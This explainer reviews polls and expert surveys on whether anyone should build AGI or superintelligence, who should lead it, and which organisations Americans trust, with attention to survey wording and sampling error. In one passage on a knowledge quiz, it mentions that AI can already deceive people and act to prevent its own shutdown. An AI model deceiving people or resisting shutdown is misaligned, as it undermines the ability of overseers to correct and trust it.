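# Who should develop artificial general intelligence first? What the public and experts say

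## What does it mean to ask who should develop AGI first?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs about as well as skilled humans across most intellectual work. Superintelligence, which some surveys call "superhuman AI", is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Several companies and at least two states are trying to build one or the other. Since at least 2018, researchers and pollsters have been asking people whom they trust with the technology, which country they want to lead, and whether they want anyone to build it.

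AGI has no agreed definition, and surveys define it differently. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare eight definitions in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND. OpenAI's charter, for instance, describes systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, ask whether a system matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they deliberately exclude specialised, economically valuable know-how from the test. Companies also have a stake in the definition. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that every leading vendor promotes its own, and it cites leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profits.

 

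These differences are large enough to change people's answers. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, although the two sound nearly the same. Surveys of the public also describe advanced AI differently. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence* chapter shows that respondents to a 2018 survey read about machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) used skilled experts as the standard, and described "expert-level AI" that runs corporate strategy and conducts research without human guidance. A person could reasonably welcome the AI described in the 2018 survey and dread the AI described in the 2025 one.

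In late 2026, the main American companies trying to develop AGI are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, through Google DeepMind. Meta and xAI have declared the same aim, as have the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI. Aguirre's *Who's Involved?* collects statements in which these companies' leaders describe their goals, using different terms. Anthropic's Dario Amodei dislikes the term AGI and talks of "powerful AI", while Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, is named after its one product. Governments have also taken up the goal. President Donald Trump has said that the United States "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world", a statement that appears in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026).

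Much of the argument that it matters who is first rests on a feedback loop. AI systems already help to write code and design experiments for their successors. If one developer's systems could do nearly all of that research, each improved system would speed up work on the next, and a lead of a few months might grow into one that no rival could close. Sarma and colleagues write that the speed-up "could be dramatic". The Future of Life Institute told its respondents that many AI researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks. Another worry is what an adversary would do with the strongest systems. Former President Joe Biden wanted to keep AI technology from countries like China for fear of cyberattacks and military use.

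Still, "first" can refer to different moments. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capable system exists (probably inside the company that made it), when people use it widely, and when it changes the economy. American factories waited two to four decades for the productivity gains from electricity. AI may spread much faster, but a country could still be first to develop AGI and second to use it widely or see it change the economy. In Perry World House's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* (2025), a University of Pennsylvania conference report, panellists criticised the "AGI race" as ill-defined, with no clear finishing line or theory of what victory would bring.

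### Six questions that sound alike

Reports of polls often run together questions that have little to do with one another. Here are six, each with an invented example:

1. Who is ahead? "Which country has the more advanced AI today, the United States or China?"
2. Who will get there first? "Which of these companies do you expect to build AI as capable as a human expert before the others do?"
3. How important is it that one's country leads? "How important is it to you that the United States leads the world in AI?"
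4. Whom does one trust to build or run the technology? "Which of these organisations would you trust most to build AI that outperforms every human?"
5. What would one give up for a lead? "Would you accept weaker safety rules if they kept the United States ahead of China?"
6. Should anyone build it? "Should the law allow anyone to build AI that outperforms every human?"

The perceived leader, the country or organisation that a respondent believes is ahead now, may differ from the preferred developer, the one the respondent would most like, or least object to, as the first to build advanced AI. Someone can consistently think China is ahead, expect an American company to finish first, trust neither, and want development stopped. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* likewise distinguishes being seen as the most capable from being the most trusted. The perceived leader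 also depends on what a respondent has in mind. The Perry World House panellists, for example, placed the United States ahead on models, computing power and investment but behind on adoption.

The third and fifth questions are the easiest pair to confuse. An importance question lets respondents rate leadership highly without giving anything up, while a trade-off question makes them choose between two goods, such as safety rules and a lead over China. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* answers "a resounding yes" to whether the public sees AI as a "must-win" contest, but the evidence is two ratings, on a scale of one to ten, of how important American leadership is and how concerning Chinese leadership would be. Those ratings don't measure what people would sacrifice to win.

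Trust to develop AI should also be separated from trust to manage it, since someone might want a company to build a system and a public body to control it. In the 2018 survey by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, respondents rated their trust in various organisations to do each. The two sets of ratings in the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* differ somewhat even for the same organisation, and some organisations appear in only one set.

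### Why the evidence is mostly indirect

Surveys seldom ask "who should develop AGI first?" outright. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, found "little focus" on whom the public would trust to oversee advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute knew of no earlier large public survey specifically about AGI and superintelligence when it published *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). In July 2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* described a literature that still mostly covered general attitudes to AI, one country at a time.

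Several surveys come close to asking who should develop AGI first. Sargent and colleagues asked "who would you trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems, which is about running the technology, not developing it first. The Future of Life Institute asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, but the body that decides this need not build the AI itself. Zhang and Dafoe did ask about development, but of AI in general rather than AGI. We therefore have to infer the public's preferred developer from related questions, and each change of wording weakens the inference.

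### Who answers, and how far chance can move the result

In a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from a population, so that everyone has a known chance of selection and the pollster can calculate the sampling error. An opt-in panel is a pool of volunteers from which pollsters draw a sample, weighting the answers to resemble the population. If people under 30 are 10% of the sample but 20% of adults, each of their answers counts double. Probability samples need weighting too, because some people are harder to reach. Sargent and colleagues, for example, adjusted their 2,000 responses to match census figures on age, sex, race, education, income and household size.

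Weighting only corrects for what the pollster measures. If volunteers are keener on technology than other people of the same age and schooling, weighting by age and schooling does not remove that bias. Pew Research Center compared six online surveys in 2023 and found that the opt-in samples had about twice the average error of the probability-based ones. This is a particular concern for AI polling. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) examined the sampling methods of 112 studies and found that only 18% used probability samples, while 43% recruited people online without quotas or adjustments.

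Even a perfect random sample misses the true figure by a little. Kennedy and Atske (2026), in *How precise are polls really?*, call the margin of error "wiggle room". For 1,000 people, at the usual 95% confidence level and with opinion evenly split, Dreksler and colleagues work it out as

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1000}} \approx 0.031,$$

or about 3 percentage points either way. The 95% means that if the pollster repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the true figure. Subgroups are shakier: for 250 people the margin is about 6 points.

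Now suppose two such polls differ by 5 points. Both can be off, in opposite directions, so the margin on the difference is larger than either margin alone, at about 4.4 points ($\sqrt{3.1^2 + 3.1^2}$). A 5-point gap just exceeds that, but it is still weak evidence of a real difference because the formula covers only random sampling error. According to Brewminate's *Key things to know about election polls in the United States*, a reprint of a Pew guide, the real margin in such polls is often about double the reported one. Doubling both margins raises the margin on the difference to about 8.8 points, well above the 5-point gap.

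A 30-point gap is more than three times even the doubled margin, so chance can't explain it. The cause must be who answered, when they answered, or what the pollster asked. In mid-2026, for example, 12% of Americans told Pew that the United States was more advanced in AI than China, while 51% told the consultancy Public First, in a poll reported by Futurism, that their country was leading. Pew let people answer that the two countries were equally advanced. Futurism lists three answers from the Public First poll, which add up to 100% and don't include a tie. This difference can explain only part of the 39-point gap, because only 18% of Pew's respondents chose the tie.

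### What the wording does

A forced-choice question makes respondents pick one option from a list. It produces a clear ranking, but it doesn't record second choices or show whether people chose with enthusiasm or resignation. A person who distrusts every organisation on the list still has to name the least bad one, unless the pollster offers a way to decline. Sargent and colleagues offered "none of the above", which was the most common answer, and interpreted it as having no opinion. It could equally mean "I trust none of these", which would be quite a strong opinion.

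"Don't know" options matter for the same reason. In a survey experiment, Zhang and Dafoe randomly assigned people to assess either American or Chinese AI research, then compared the answers. About a quarter of each group said they did not know. Without that option, many of those people would guess, and readers of the published chart could not tell their guesses from convictions. Only 11% of the AI survey questions that Dreksler and colleagues examined had such an option.

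What respondents read before they answer also matters. The Future of Life Institute gave its respondents definitions, named companies working on the technology, and mentioned both enormous benefits and extreme risks. Some briefing like this is hard to avoid when many people have never thought about superintelligence. But the answers then come from people who have just read a particular text, and Dreksler and colleagues warn that later accounts often quote the numbers without that text.

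For this reason, it helps to check who sponsored a poll. The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that advocates "a more cautious path" in AI, commissioned a 2024 poll that TIME reported. Respondents chose between "taking a careful controlled approach", by keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Few people want terrorists to have dangerous tools, so a majority for caution may shrink if the question is worded differently.

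The choice of which results to highlight can shape readers' impressions as much as the wording of the questions. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and its summary highlights that only 5% of Americans support fast, unregulated development. The full report on the same survey puts 17% in the group that is "bought in" to expert-level AI, because that group also includes people who would leave development to normal business processes. Companies and governments have interests of their own, so it also helps to read the question and the full set of answers before the headline in polls they pay for.

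## Do people want anyone to develop it?

Asking who should develop AGI first assumes that somebody should. In 2023, Vox argued that people were discussing how to control a superhuman intelligence without first settling whether they wanted one. The article reported a YouGov poll of 1,118 Americans, conducted that September for the AI Policy Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2024 poll in TIME. In the YouGov poll, 63% said that regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reported that 16% disagreed and 21% did not know.

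Pollsters have since repeatedly found that few Americans want companies to carry on as they are. The share who want a ban varies much more from poll to poll, and depends a lot on what other options pollsters offer.

### What the Future of Life Institute found

The most detailed evidence comes from the Future of Life Institute survey. The research firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, reaching them by text message and through a panel. It reported a margin of error of 2.2 points.

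Respondents read a description of each kind of AI. The description of expert-level AI gave seven examples of what it could do, including diagnosing illness at the level of a specialist doctor, drafting binding contracts and teaching university courses. Superhuman AI was described as able to invent new technologies, outmanoeuvre human organisations in business or war, and design better AI. Both descriptions ended with a statement that people disagree about whether to develop the technology. Respondents also rated a list of benefits as reasons to develop each kind of AI, and a list of risks as reasons not to.

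Respondents also said how each kind of AI should be developed, and the institute sorted their answers into three groups. People "not bought in" thought that nobody should ever develop the technology, or that developers should wait until they could confirm it was safe and controllable. People "bought in" wanted development left to normal business processes or done as quickly as possible. The institute labelled a middle group "ambiguous".

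For expert-level AI, 56% were not bought in (57% in one table), 22% were ambiguous and 17% were bought in. For superhuman AI, the figures were 64%, 16% and 16%. So roughly one person in six was content with the development of either kind of AI under current conditions. The report's executive summary gives the bought-in share for expert-level AI as just under one in ten, but its tables give 17%.

The 64% includes both people who would wait for scientific agreement that superhuman AI is safe and people who would never build it. The figure is easy to misread because the Future of Life Institute's online summary attaches it to the first group and then mentions the second. About 30% of respondents said never, which leaves about 34% who would wait. For expert-level AI, 17% said never and 40% would wait. The share who would wait was therefore slightly lower for superhuman AI than for expert-level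 AI, while the share who rejected it outright was nearly twice as high.

### "Never", "not yet" and "only once it is safe"

"Never", "not yet" and "only once it is safe" are three different positions. People who say "never" reject the technology whatever the evidence. "Not yet" implies a pause that ends with some event, such as the creation of a regulator. "Only once it is safe" sets a test for the technology, and if nobody can pass it, the answer means "never" in practice. People in all three camps dislike the present course, so a pollster who offers only one of these answers will probably also collect support from the other two camps.

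It is unclear whether 63% of respondents in the 2023 poll wanted to prevent superintelligence or only delay it. They chose an answer about preventing it, but PC Gamer quotes the question as "whether regulation should have the goal of delaying super intelligence".

A more recent American poll combined two of the positions. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the proposal. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats and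 63% among Republicans. Because the question covered both the ban and the pause, the poll doesn't show how many of the 68% would support the permanent ban by itself.

The ban would also cover systems close to what people usually mean by AGI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks. A British bill from the same month would instead prohibit systems that can seriously damage national security by displacing or circumventing human authorities, as Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains. A system as able as a person but easy to control might be legal under the British bill but not the American one.

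In Britain, a September 2026 Opinium poll for the radio station LBC did separate stopping from pausing. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports that 37% wanted to pause development of the most powerful AI until stronger safeguards were in place, while 18% wanted to stop it altogether. Of the combined 55%, two-thirds chose a pause.

An earlier British poll found more support for a ban. YouGov surveyed 2,344 adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence and later drafted the British bill. Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows* reports that 60% supported banning "smarter-than-human" AI and 87% supported making developers prove that their systems are safe before release, so at least 47% must have supported both. Perrigo (2025) covered the poll for TIME under the headline *Brits Want to Ban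 ‘Smarter Than Human’ AI*, although the safety requirement was far more popular. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) highlights the 73% who favour "halting the quick development of superintelligence", which could mean stopping the work or only slowing it down.

### How the alternatives change support for a ban

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey shows how much the other option matters. The institute offered 1,007 likely voters, recruited from opt-in panels, three approaches in pairs. One was no regulation of AI systems themselves. Another was mandatory guardrails, meaning safety and security measures for the most advanced models. The third was a ban on building anything more powerful than today's systems. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives these results:

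- guardrails beat no regulation by 78% to 8%
- the ban beat no regulation by 63% to 17%
- guardrails beat the ban by 66% to 21%

Support for the same ban fell by 42 points when guardrails were the alternative. The AI Policy Institute interprets the 63% as a refusal to leave AI unregulated more than a call for prohibition. That seems right, and the full wording in its *AI Toplines* (2026) supports it, because the ban applied only "for the time being", until research proved that more powerful systems would be safe.

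The guardrails option also had an advantage, because its description included preventing AI from evading human control. Voters who believed regulation could achieve this had little reason to want a ban as well. Voters who were doubtful could choose the ban, but they couldn't say they would prefer guardrails that worked. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. Many people who rejected the ban must therefore have accepted a condition that could have much the same effect.

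Support for a pause also shrinks when people must weigh it against the benefits of continuing. Public First, polling for Politico in six countries, asked respondents to choose between pausing AI development because AI is already good enough and continuing it for significant benefits. According to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, between 45% (in Germany) and 51% (in Britain) chose the pause, and between 30% and 40% wanted to continue. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) adds that Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each country on 13–15 September, and that Americans who had voted for Trump favoured a pause by 44% to 40%. By contrast, 64% of the Future of Life Institute's respondents supported an "immediate pause" until the technology is proven safe, but they could also support every other policy on the list.

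Very few people want to stop AI completely. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on YouGov interviews with 2,051 American adults in mid-September 2026, reports that people wanted to slow AI down rather than stop it, partly because most expected medical and scientific breakthroughs and thought their country had to compete. *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024), from the American technology think tank ITIF, reports a similar pattern in Britain. Only 21% thought creating superintelligence was a good idea, but a ban on new AI research was the only policy that more people opposed than supported. People can object to superintelligence and still want the other products of AI research.

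### Did the sponsors get the answers they wanted?

Several of these numbers come from organisations that want tighter limits on AI. The Future of Life Institute asked respondents to rate human extinction and uncontrollable machines as reasons not to develop superhuman AI, which may well have made their later answers more cautious. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, which has a similar weakness, 84% agreed with a statement that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI and that Congress should address it. The institute says its main questions pair each option with its strongest objection, but the three questions comparing guardrails, a ban and no regulation two at a time include no objections.

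In fairness to the Future of Life Institute, it also had respondents rate benefits, and majorities endorsed every one. For expert-level AI, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop it, and 75% said the same of wider access to education and healthcare. The least popular benefit, new institutions for cooperation, still reached 57%. No risk of expert-level AI got above 64% as a reason not to develop it. Respondents had therefore heard the case for the technology and largely accepted it, but most were still not persuaded that it should be developed. For superhuman AI, the top benefit, solving major scientific challenges, was almost level at 67% with the top risks, extinction and loss of control, at 66%.

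The risk ratings may even be too low. Some 23% called potential human extinction a *bad* reason not to develop superhuman AI. The scale ran from "very good reason not to develop" to "very bad", so someone who thinks extinction would be very bad could easily pick the wrong end. A few may instead have meant that they consider extinction too unlikely to worry about.

By the end, the respondents had considered 25 reasons for and against advanced AI. Few people do this in ordinary life, so the respondents weren't typical, even though the lists were balanced.

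The institute also emphasises that better-informed people were more cautious. On a 16-item test of what AI can do, 71% of high scorers were not bought in to expert-level AI, against 45% of low scorers. But respondents earned points for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, so a high score partly reflects having heard alarming news. People who *described themselves* as having advanced or expert knowledge leaned the other way, with 46% supporting unrestricted development, as did 52% of respondents who work in AI or machine learning. Heavily regulated development was the most popular approach among those AI workers, though, so at least a few must have supported both. Some respondents probably agree with whatever policy they are asked about.

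Pollsters who do not campaign on AI have found similar unease. In February 2026, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). That autumn, a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that 64% thought the pace was too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) adds that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

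These results make it unlikely that campaigners invented the public's caution. They don't confirm that 30% of Americans would never build superhuman AI, because someone can think development is too fast and still want it to continue. The closest figure from a sponsor that does not campaign is LBC's 18% for stopping the most powerful AI altogether, but it comes from another country and a differently worded question.

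### Why it still matters who comes first

Most Americans expect advanced AI whether or not they want it. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 75% thought somebody would develop expert-level AI, and only 15% thought something would prevent it. For superhuman AI, the figures were 67% and 23%. Nearly half (49%) thought expert-level AI would arrive within two years, and the same share thought superhuman AI would arrive within five. About half expected developers to build expert-level AI quickly and with minimal safeguards.

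If 67% of respondents expect superhuman AI and 64% do not support it, at least 31% must hold both views. The minimum overlap for expert-level AI is also 31%. When these people name a developer, they are only choosing the one they would mind least, so a high score for a company or country is not evidence that the public wants that developer to go ahead.

The choice of developer also matters to people who would allow development once it is safe, because someone has to run the tests and decide whether the results are good enough. A company that would profit from a pass might set an easier test than a public regulator would, so two people who both answer "only once it is safe" may disagree about whose judgment they would accept.

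## Which organisations do Americans trust to develop or run advanced AI?

The baseline survey of American opinion dates from June 2018, more than four years before the release of ChatGPT. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, asked people how much confidence they had in various organisations "to develop AI in the best interests of the public". The options were "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not too much", "no confidence" and "I don't know". Each of the 2,000 adults surveyed rated five organisations chosen at random from a list of 15, so only about 600 to 730 people rated any one organisation, and the margin of error on each figure is roughly 4 points.

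The sample came from the polling firm YouGov. It interviewed 2,387 members of its online panel and kept 2,000 who matched American adults on gender, age, race and education, as Zhang and Dafoe (2020), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain. These are the results for all 15 organisations:

| Organisation | A great deal of confidence | A great deal or a fair amount | Don't know |
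|---|---|---|---|
| University researchers | 14% | 50% | 15% |
| US military | 17% | 49% | 12% |
| Technology companies | 10% | 44% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 11% | 44% | 11% |
| International research organisation (e.g. CERN) | 12% | 41% | 19% |
| Amazon | 11% | 40% | 12% |
| Non-profit (e.g. OpenAI) | 10% | 40% | 23% |
| Google | 12% | 39% | 13% |
| National Security Agency | 10% | 38% | 13% |
| Apple | 10% | 37% | 14% |
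| FBI | 9% | 35% | 12% |
| CIA | 8% | 35% | 13% |
| NATO | 4% | 30% | 21% |
| US civilian government | 6% | 30% | 14% |
| Facebook | 4% | 19% | 13% |

Only university researchers reached 50%, and their one-point lead over the military is too small to be meaningful. Between Microsoft and the CIA in the ranking, neighbouring organisations are too close to separate. Chance can't explain the military's 20-point lead over the civilian government, or how far Facebook fell behind every other organisation.

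People seem to have answered largely from their general opinion of each institution, since few can have known how good the US military was at AI research. Zhang and Dafoe point to a 2016 Pew survey in which an overwhelming majority trusted the military and scientists to act in the public interest, while 73% had little or no confidence in elected officials. Facebook had just been through the Cambridge Analytica scandal over a leak of its users' data, but it had also done badly in a pilot survey that Zhang and Dafoe ran in July 2017, before the scandal.

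The 40% figure for OpenAI needs the most care because it measures confidence in a kind of organisation that OpenAI soon stopped being. Respondents who moved the mouse over OpenAI's name read that it was a non-profit, backed by technology investors, that "seeks to develop safe AI". In March 2019, two months after the first report came out, OpenAI announced that it was restructuring to attract investment. The figure therefore can't serve as an early measure of confidence in the company of 2026. Nearly a quarter of those who rated OpenAI said they didn't know. Among the rest, just over half had confidence in it, compared with 59% for university researchers.

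CERN, the European physics laboratory, was on the list because some policy researchers had proposed a politically neutral AI laboratory modelled on it, to keep rival states from racing each other. Respondents' confidence in CERN was 11 points higher than in the American civilian government. This is striking because many of them had probably never heard of CERN, though they were given a rather flattering description of it ("the largest particle physics laboratory in the world").

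Zhang and Dafoe also asked about confidence in organisations to *manage* the development and use of AI. Technology companies came first with 42%, ahead of the Partnership on AI (an association of companies, academics and civil society groups) with 39%, CERN-like bodies with 37%, the United Nations with 29% and the federal government with 27%. This question did not cover university researchers or the military, so the results don't show whether people who trusted them to build AI would also have trusted them to manage it.

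Zhang and Dafoe found that confidence in companies, governments or international bodies did not predict support for developing AI, which limits what anyone can infer from these ratings. With genetically modified food and nanotechnology, by contrast, people who trust the institutions in charge tend to be more favourable to the technology. Zhang and Dafoe hadn't planned this analysis in advance and call it exploratory, but the result fits the finding that many Americans expect advanced AI without wanting it.

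### RAND's question about who should run it

In March and April 2025, Sargent and colleagues surveyed 2,000 members of RAND's American Life Panel about systems much closer to AGI. They first asked how important it was that "a responsible entity" monitor and oversee AI systems that rival or exceed human abilities. On a ten-point scale, 48% gave it a 10 and 78% gave it at least a 6.

Then came the question of who would be in charge. As AI systems become increasingly capable, "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" Respondents had to pick one of seven answers, which appeared in random order:

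- a foreign government
- a multinational partnership
- a public-private partnership
- private firms
- the US government
- no oversight necessary
- none of the above

"None of the above" was the most common single answer. More than half of the people who chose something else picked one of the two partnerships. Private firms and the US government each had moderate support.

"None of the above" must have received at least about a fifth of all votes, because each of the two partnerships had fewer votes than it did, yet together they had more than half of the remaining votes. If "none of the above" had received only 15%, for instance, the partnerships would together have had less than 30%, well short of the 42.5% needed for half of the remainder. The headline preference for partnerships therefore leaves out many people and doesn't show that a majority of Americans want one.

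The wording may also have increased support for partnerships. The question combined two jobs, "manage and operate". For someone who wants a company to run the systems under government supervision, the public-private partnership is the only natural answer. The word "partnership" also has pleasant associations, which may have mattered because respondents chose between short labels. Sargent and colleagues have fairly specific arrangements in mind, such as consortia of companies, universities and public laboratories, or an international body that inspects training facilities and keeps a register of approved operators.

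Even so, the support for multinational partnerships is hard to dismiss, because the same respondents had strongly favoured American leadership in AI. Similarly, Gallup found that most Americans favoured independent expert testing of AI and multilateral cooperation in developing it.

The RAND team also examined which respondents preferred which option. They used a multinomial logit, a statistical model that estimates how each characteristic changes the odds of choosing one answer over a reference answer, here "none of the above", while holding the other characteristics fixed. For multinational partnerships, the part of the model that concerns monitoring is

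$$\ln\frac{P(\text{multinational partnership})}{P(\text{none of the above})} = \dots + 0.208 \times (\text{importance of monitoring}).$$

People who care more about oversight are more likely to choose international bodies and less likely to choose private firms. Each extra point of importance on the 1-to-10 scale multiplies the odds of choosing an international body by $e^{0.208} \approx 1.23$. Going from 1 to 10 multiplies those odds by about 6.5 and the odds of choosing the US government by about 2.7, while cutting the odds of choosing private firms by more than half.

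Each additional point of worry about Chinese leadership in AI raised the odds of choosing the US government by 14% and private firms by 11%, but had no clear relation to choosing either kind of partnership. Men's odds of choosing private firms over "none of the above" were about 2.6 times women's, and the ratio was the same for public-private partnerships. Part of this gap may come from men being more willing to name someone, since the model compares every choice with "none of the above".

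### Rating each organisation, or choosing one

The two surveys can't show that Americans shifted their trust from universities and the military in 2018 to partnerships in 2025, because RAND did not include universities or the military as options, and Zhang and Dafoe did not include a public-private partnership to develop AI. The surveys also used different kinds of questions.

When people rate organisations one at a time, they can approve of all or none of them, but when asked whom they trust most, they have to choose one. Suppose that 100 people all have a fair amount of confidence in university researchers, while 40 of them have a great deal of confidence in the military, another 35 in a big company and the other 25 in the federal government. Universities would come first in the ratings, with 100% having at least a fair amount of confidence in them. If the pollster asked whom they trusted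 *most*, nobody would choose universities and the military would come first with 40%.

In the 2018 data, university researchers had the highest total, but more people had a great deal of confidence in the military (17%) than in university researchers (14%). The difference is within the margin of error, but the military could well have come first if Zhang and Dafoe had made respondents choose only one.

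The results of a single-choice question also depend on how the pollster divides up the options. RAND offered one option for the American government and two for partnerships. If it had offered a single "partnership" option, that might have beaten "none of the above". If it had split the government into a civilian agency and the military, the government's vote might have split too. Ratings avoid this problem because people rate each company separately, so adding a sixth company doesn't draw support from the other five.

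Respondents may rate a category of organisation differently from its individual members. In 2018, 44% had confidence in "tech companies" to develop AI, but the five named companies averaged 36%. Facebook accounts for about half of that gap. Perhaps the rest arises because people associate "tech companies" with useful products but remember specific grievances when asked about a named company.

Survey questions that ask people to choose one organisation better match the question of who should develop AGI first, since only one can be first. Questions that ask people to rate each organisation are better at showing which developers they would tolerate. An organisation that half the public moderately trusts might be a more acceptable winner than one that a fifth strongly prefers and everyone else dislikes.

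### Who should decide whether to build it

The Future of Life Institute asked respondents who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. International scientific organisations came first, with national regulatory agencies a very close second. Independent scientific organisations came third and the technology companies developing AI came fourth, for both expert-level and superhuman AI. Around half of adults favoured either international or independent scientific organisations.

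The exception was the roughly 15% of adults who scored lowest on the Future of Life Institute's test of knowledge about what AI can do. They put technology companies first, while high scorers put international scientific organisations first and independent ones second. The institute did not test any explanation for this pattern, but other answers in the survey suggest a few.

Low scorers were less worried about the apparent dangers of company control. 48% of them thought that concentrating power in whoever creates superhuman AI was a good reason not to develop it, compared with 75% of high scorers. People who are less concerned about who holds that power may be more willing to leave the decision to those who understand the technology. Low scorers also trusted AI companies' executives and engineers for guidance on safety as much as they trusted university researchers.

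Low scorers may also have picked the answer that was more familiar to them. The description of expert-level AI listed Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as companies working on it, while the answer "independent scientific organisations" included no examples. Among low scorers, 29% had never used an AI tool.

Some low scorers may not have been paying attention. Someone who answers 16 quiz items at random will usually score low, and will then answer the later questions at random too. Low scorers were also less impressed than others by the benefits of expert-level AI. Among them, 68% considered curing diseases a good reason to develop it, compared with 91% of high scorers. Careless answers could explain this gap, but it could equally come from people with no strong feelings about AI in either direction. The group also had only about 300 people, so a narrow lead for the companies could be due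 to chance.

Ignorance can't fully explain why people lean towards technology companies. The respondents who were "bought in" to expert-level AI also wanted technology companies to decide, and a third of these respondents described their knowledge of AI as advanced or expert. One in five worked in technology. The companies therefore draw support both from people who know little about what AI can do and from people who are close to the industry, or feel that they are.

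In April 2025 Pew reported that 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In Anthropic's first survey of the general public, only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, while 43% trusted independent experts, according to Leodex's *Anthropic Survey*. More people also trusted governments and international bodies than trusted the companies. Tokenfeed's *Americans trust AI companies less than almost anything else* reports that Anthropic polled 51,993 people in November and December 2025, so the sampling error is tiny, and an AI company had no obvious reason to want this result.

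Republicans are somewhat more trusting. In a December 2025 poll of 2,257 likely voters, 18% of Republicans, 9% of independents and 8% of Democrats trusted companies to "adequately prioritize safety", according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks on AI*. The poll's sponsor, Demand Progress, campaigns against the industry's influence on AI policy, and "adequately" is a fairly demanding standard.

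The 2018 figure (44%) measured trust in companies to *develop* AI, while the 2025 figure (15%) measured trust in them to *decide* how it is developed and used, so the two don't show that confidence fell.

### Which companies have Americans heard of?

People need some idea of what a company is before they can trust it, and many Americans have none. In March 2026, *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) asked 2,187 registered voters whether they had heard of each of ten technology companies and an invented one, Moros. Only 1.8% claimed to have heard of Moros, so few people were ticking boxes at random. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 adults a similar question about AI tools, most of which were listed with their maker's name.

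| Company | Heard of the company (Alvarez and colleagues) | Heard of its AI tool (Verasight) | Used the tool in the past 30 days (Verasight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 96% | 83% | 46% |
| Meta | at least 92% | 67% | 11% |
| OpenAI | 74% | 90% | 45% |
| Anthropic | 47% | 51% | 9% |
| xAI | 15% | 51% | 8% |

(The last column covers the 96% who had heard of at least one tool.)

The gap for xAI is too large to be explained by differences in the samples and dates. Very few people know the company, but half of adults know its chatbot Grok, which Verasight listed with Elon Musk's name. OpenAI is also less well known than ChatGPT. Google and Meta are better known than their chatbots because they were household names long before they had them.

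Awareness of Anthropic also varies by party and education. Alvarez and colleagues found that Democrats were 20 percentage points more likely than Republicans to have heard of it, and people with postgraduate degrees were 26 points more likely than those who had not gone beyond high school. Polls on attitudes to Anthropic that exclude people who haven't heard of it will over-represent Democrats and people with postgraduate degrees.

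Among adults who had recently used generative AI, 33.7% preferred ChatGPT, 18.2% Google's Gemini and 6.1% Anthropic's Claude, according to YouGov (2026). These preferences do not show which company people want to build a superintelligence, since people choose a chatbot because it is free, good at homework or already on their phone.

### Reputation, before and after the Pentagon dispute

The annual reputation ranking by Axios and the Harris Poll is the best-known measure of how Americans regard particular companies. In 2024, Google's parent Alphabet scored 77.6, OpenAI 71.8 and Meta 59.6. Axios' *Americans don't trust social media companies with AI* (2024) attributed the low scores of Meta and X to lasting disenchantment with social media.

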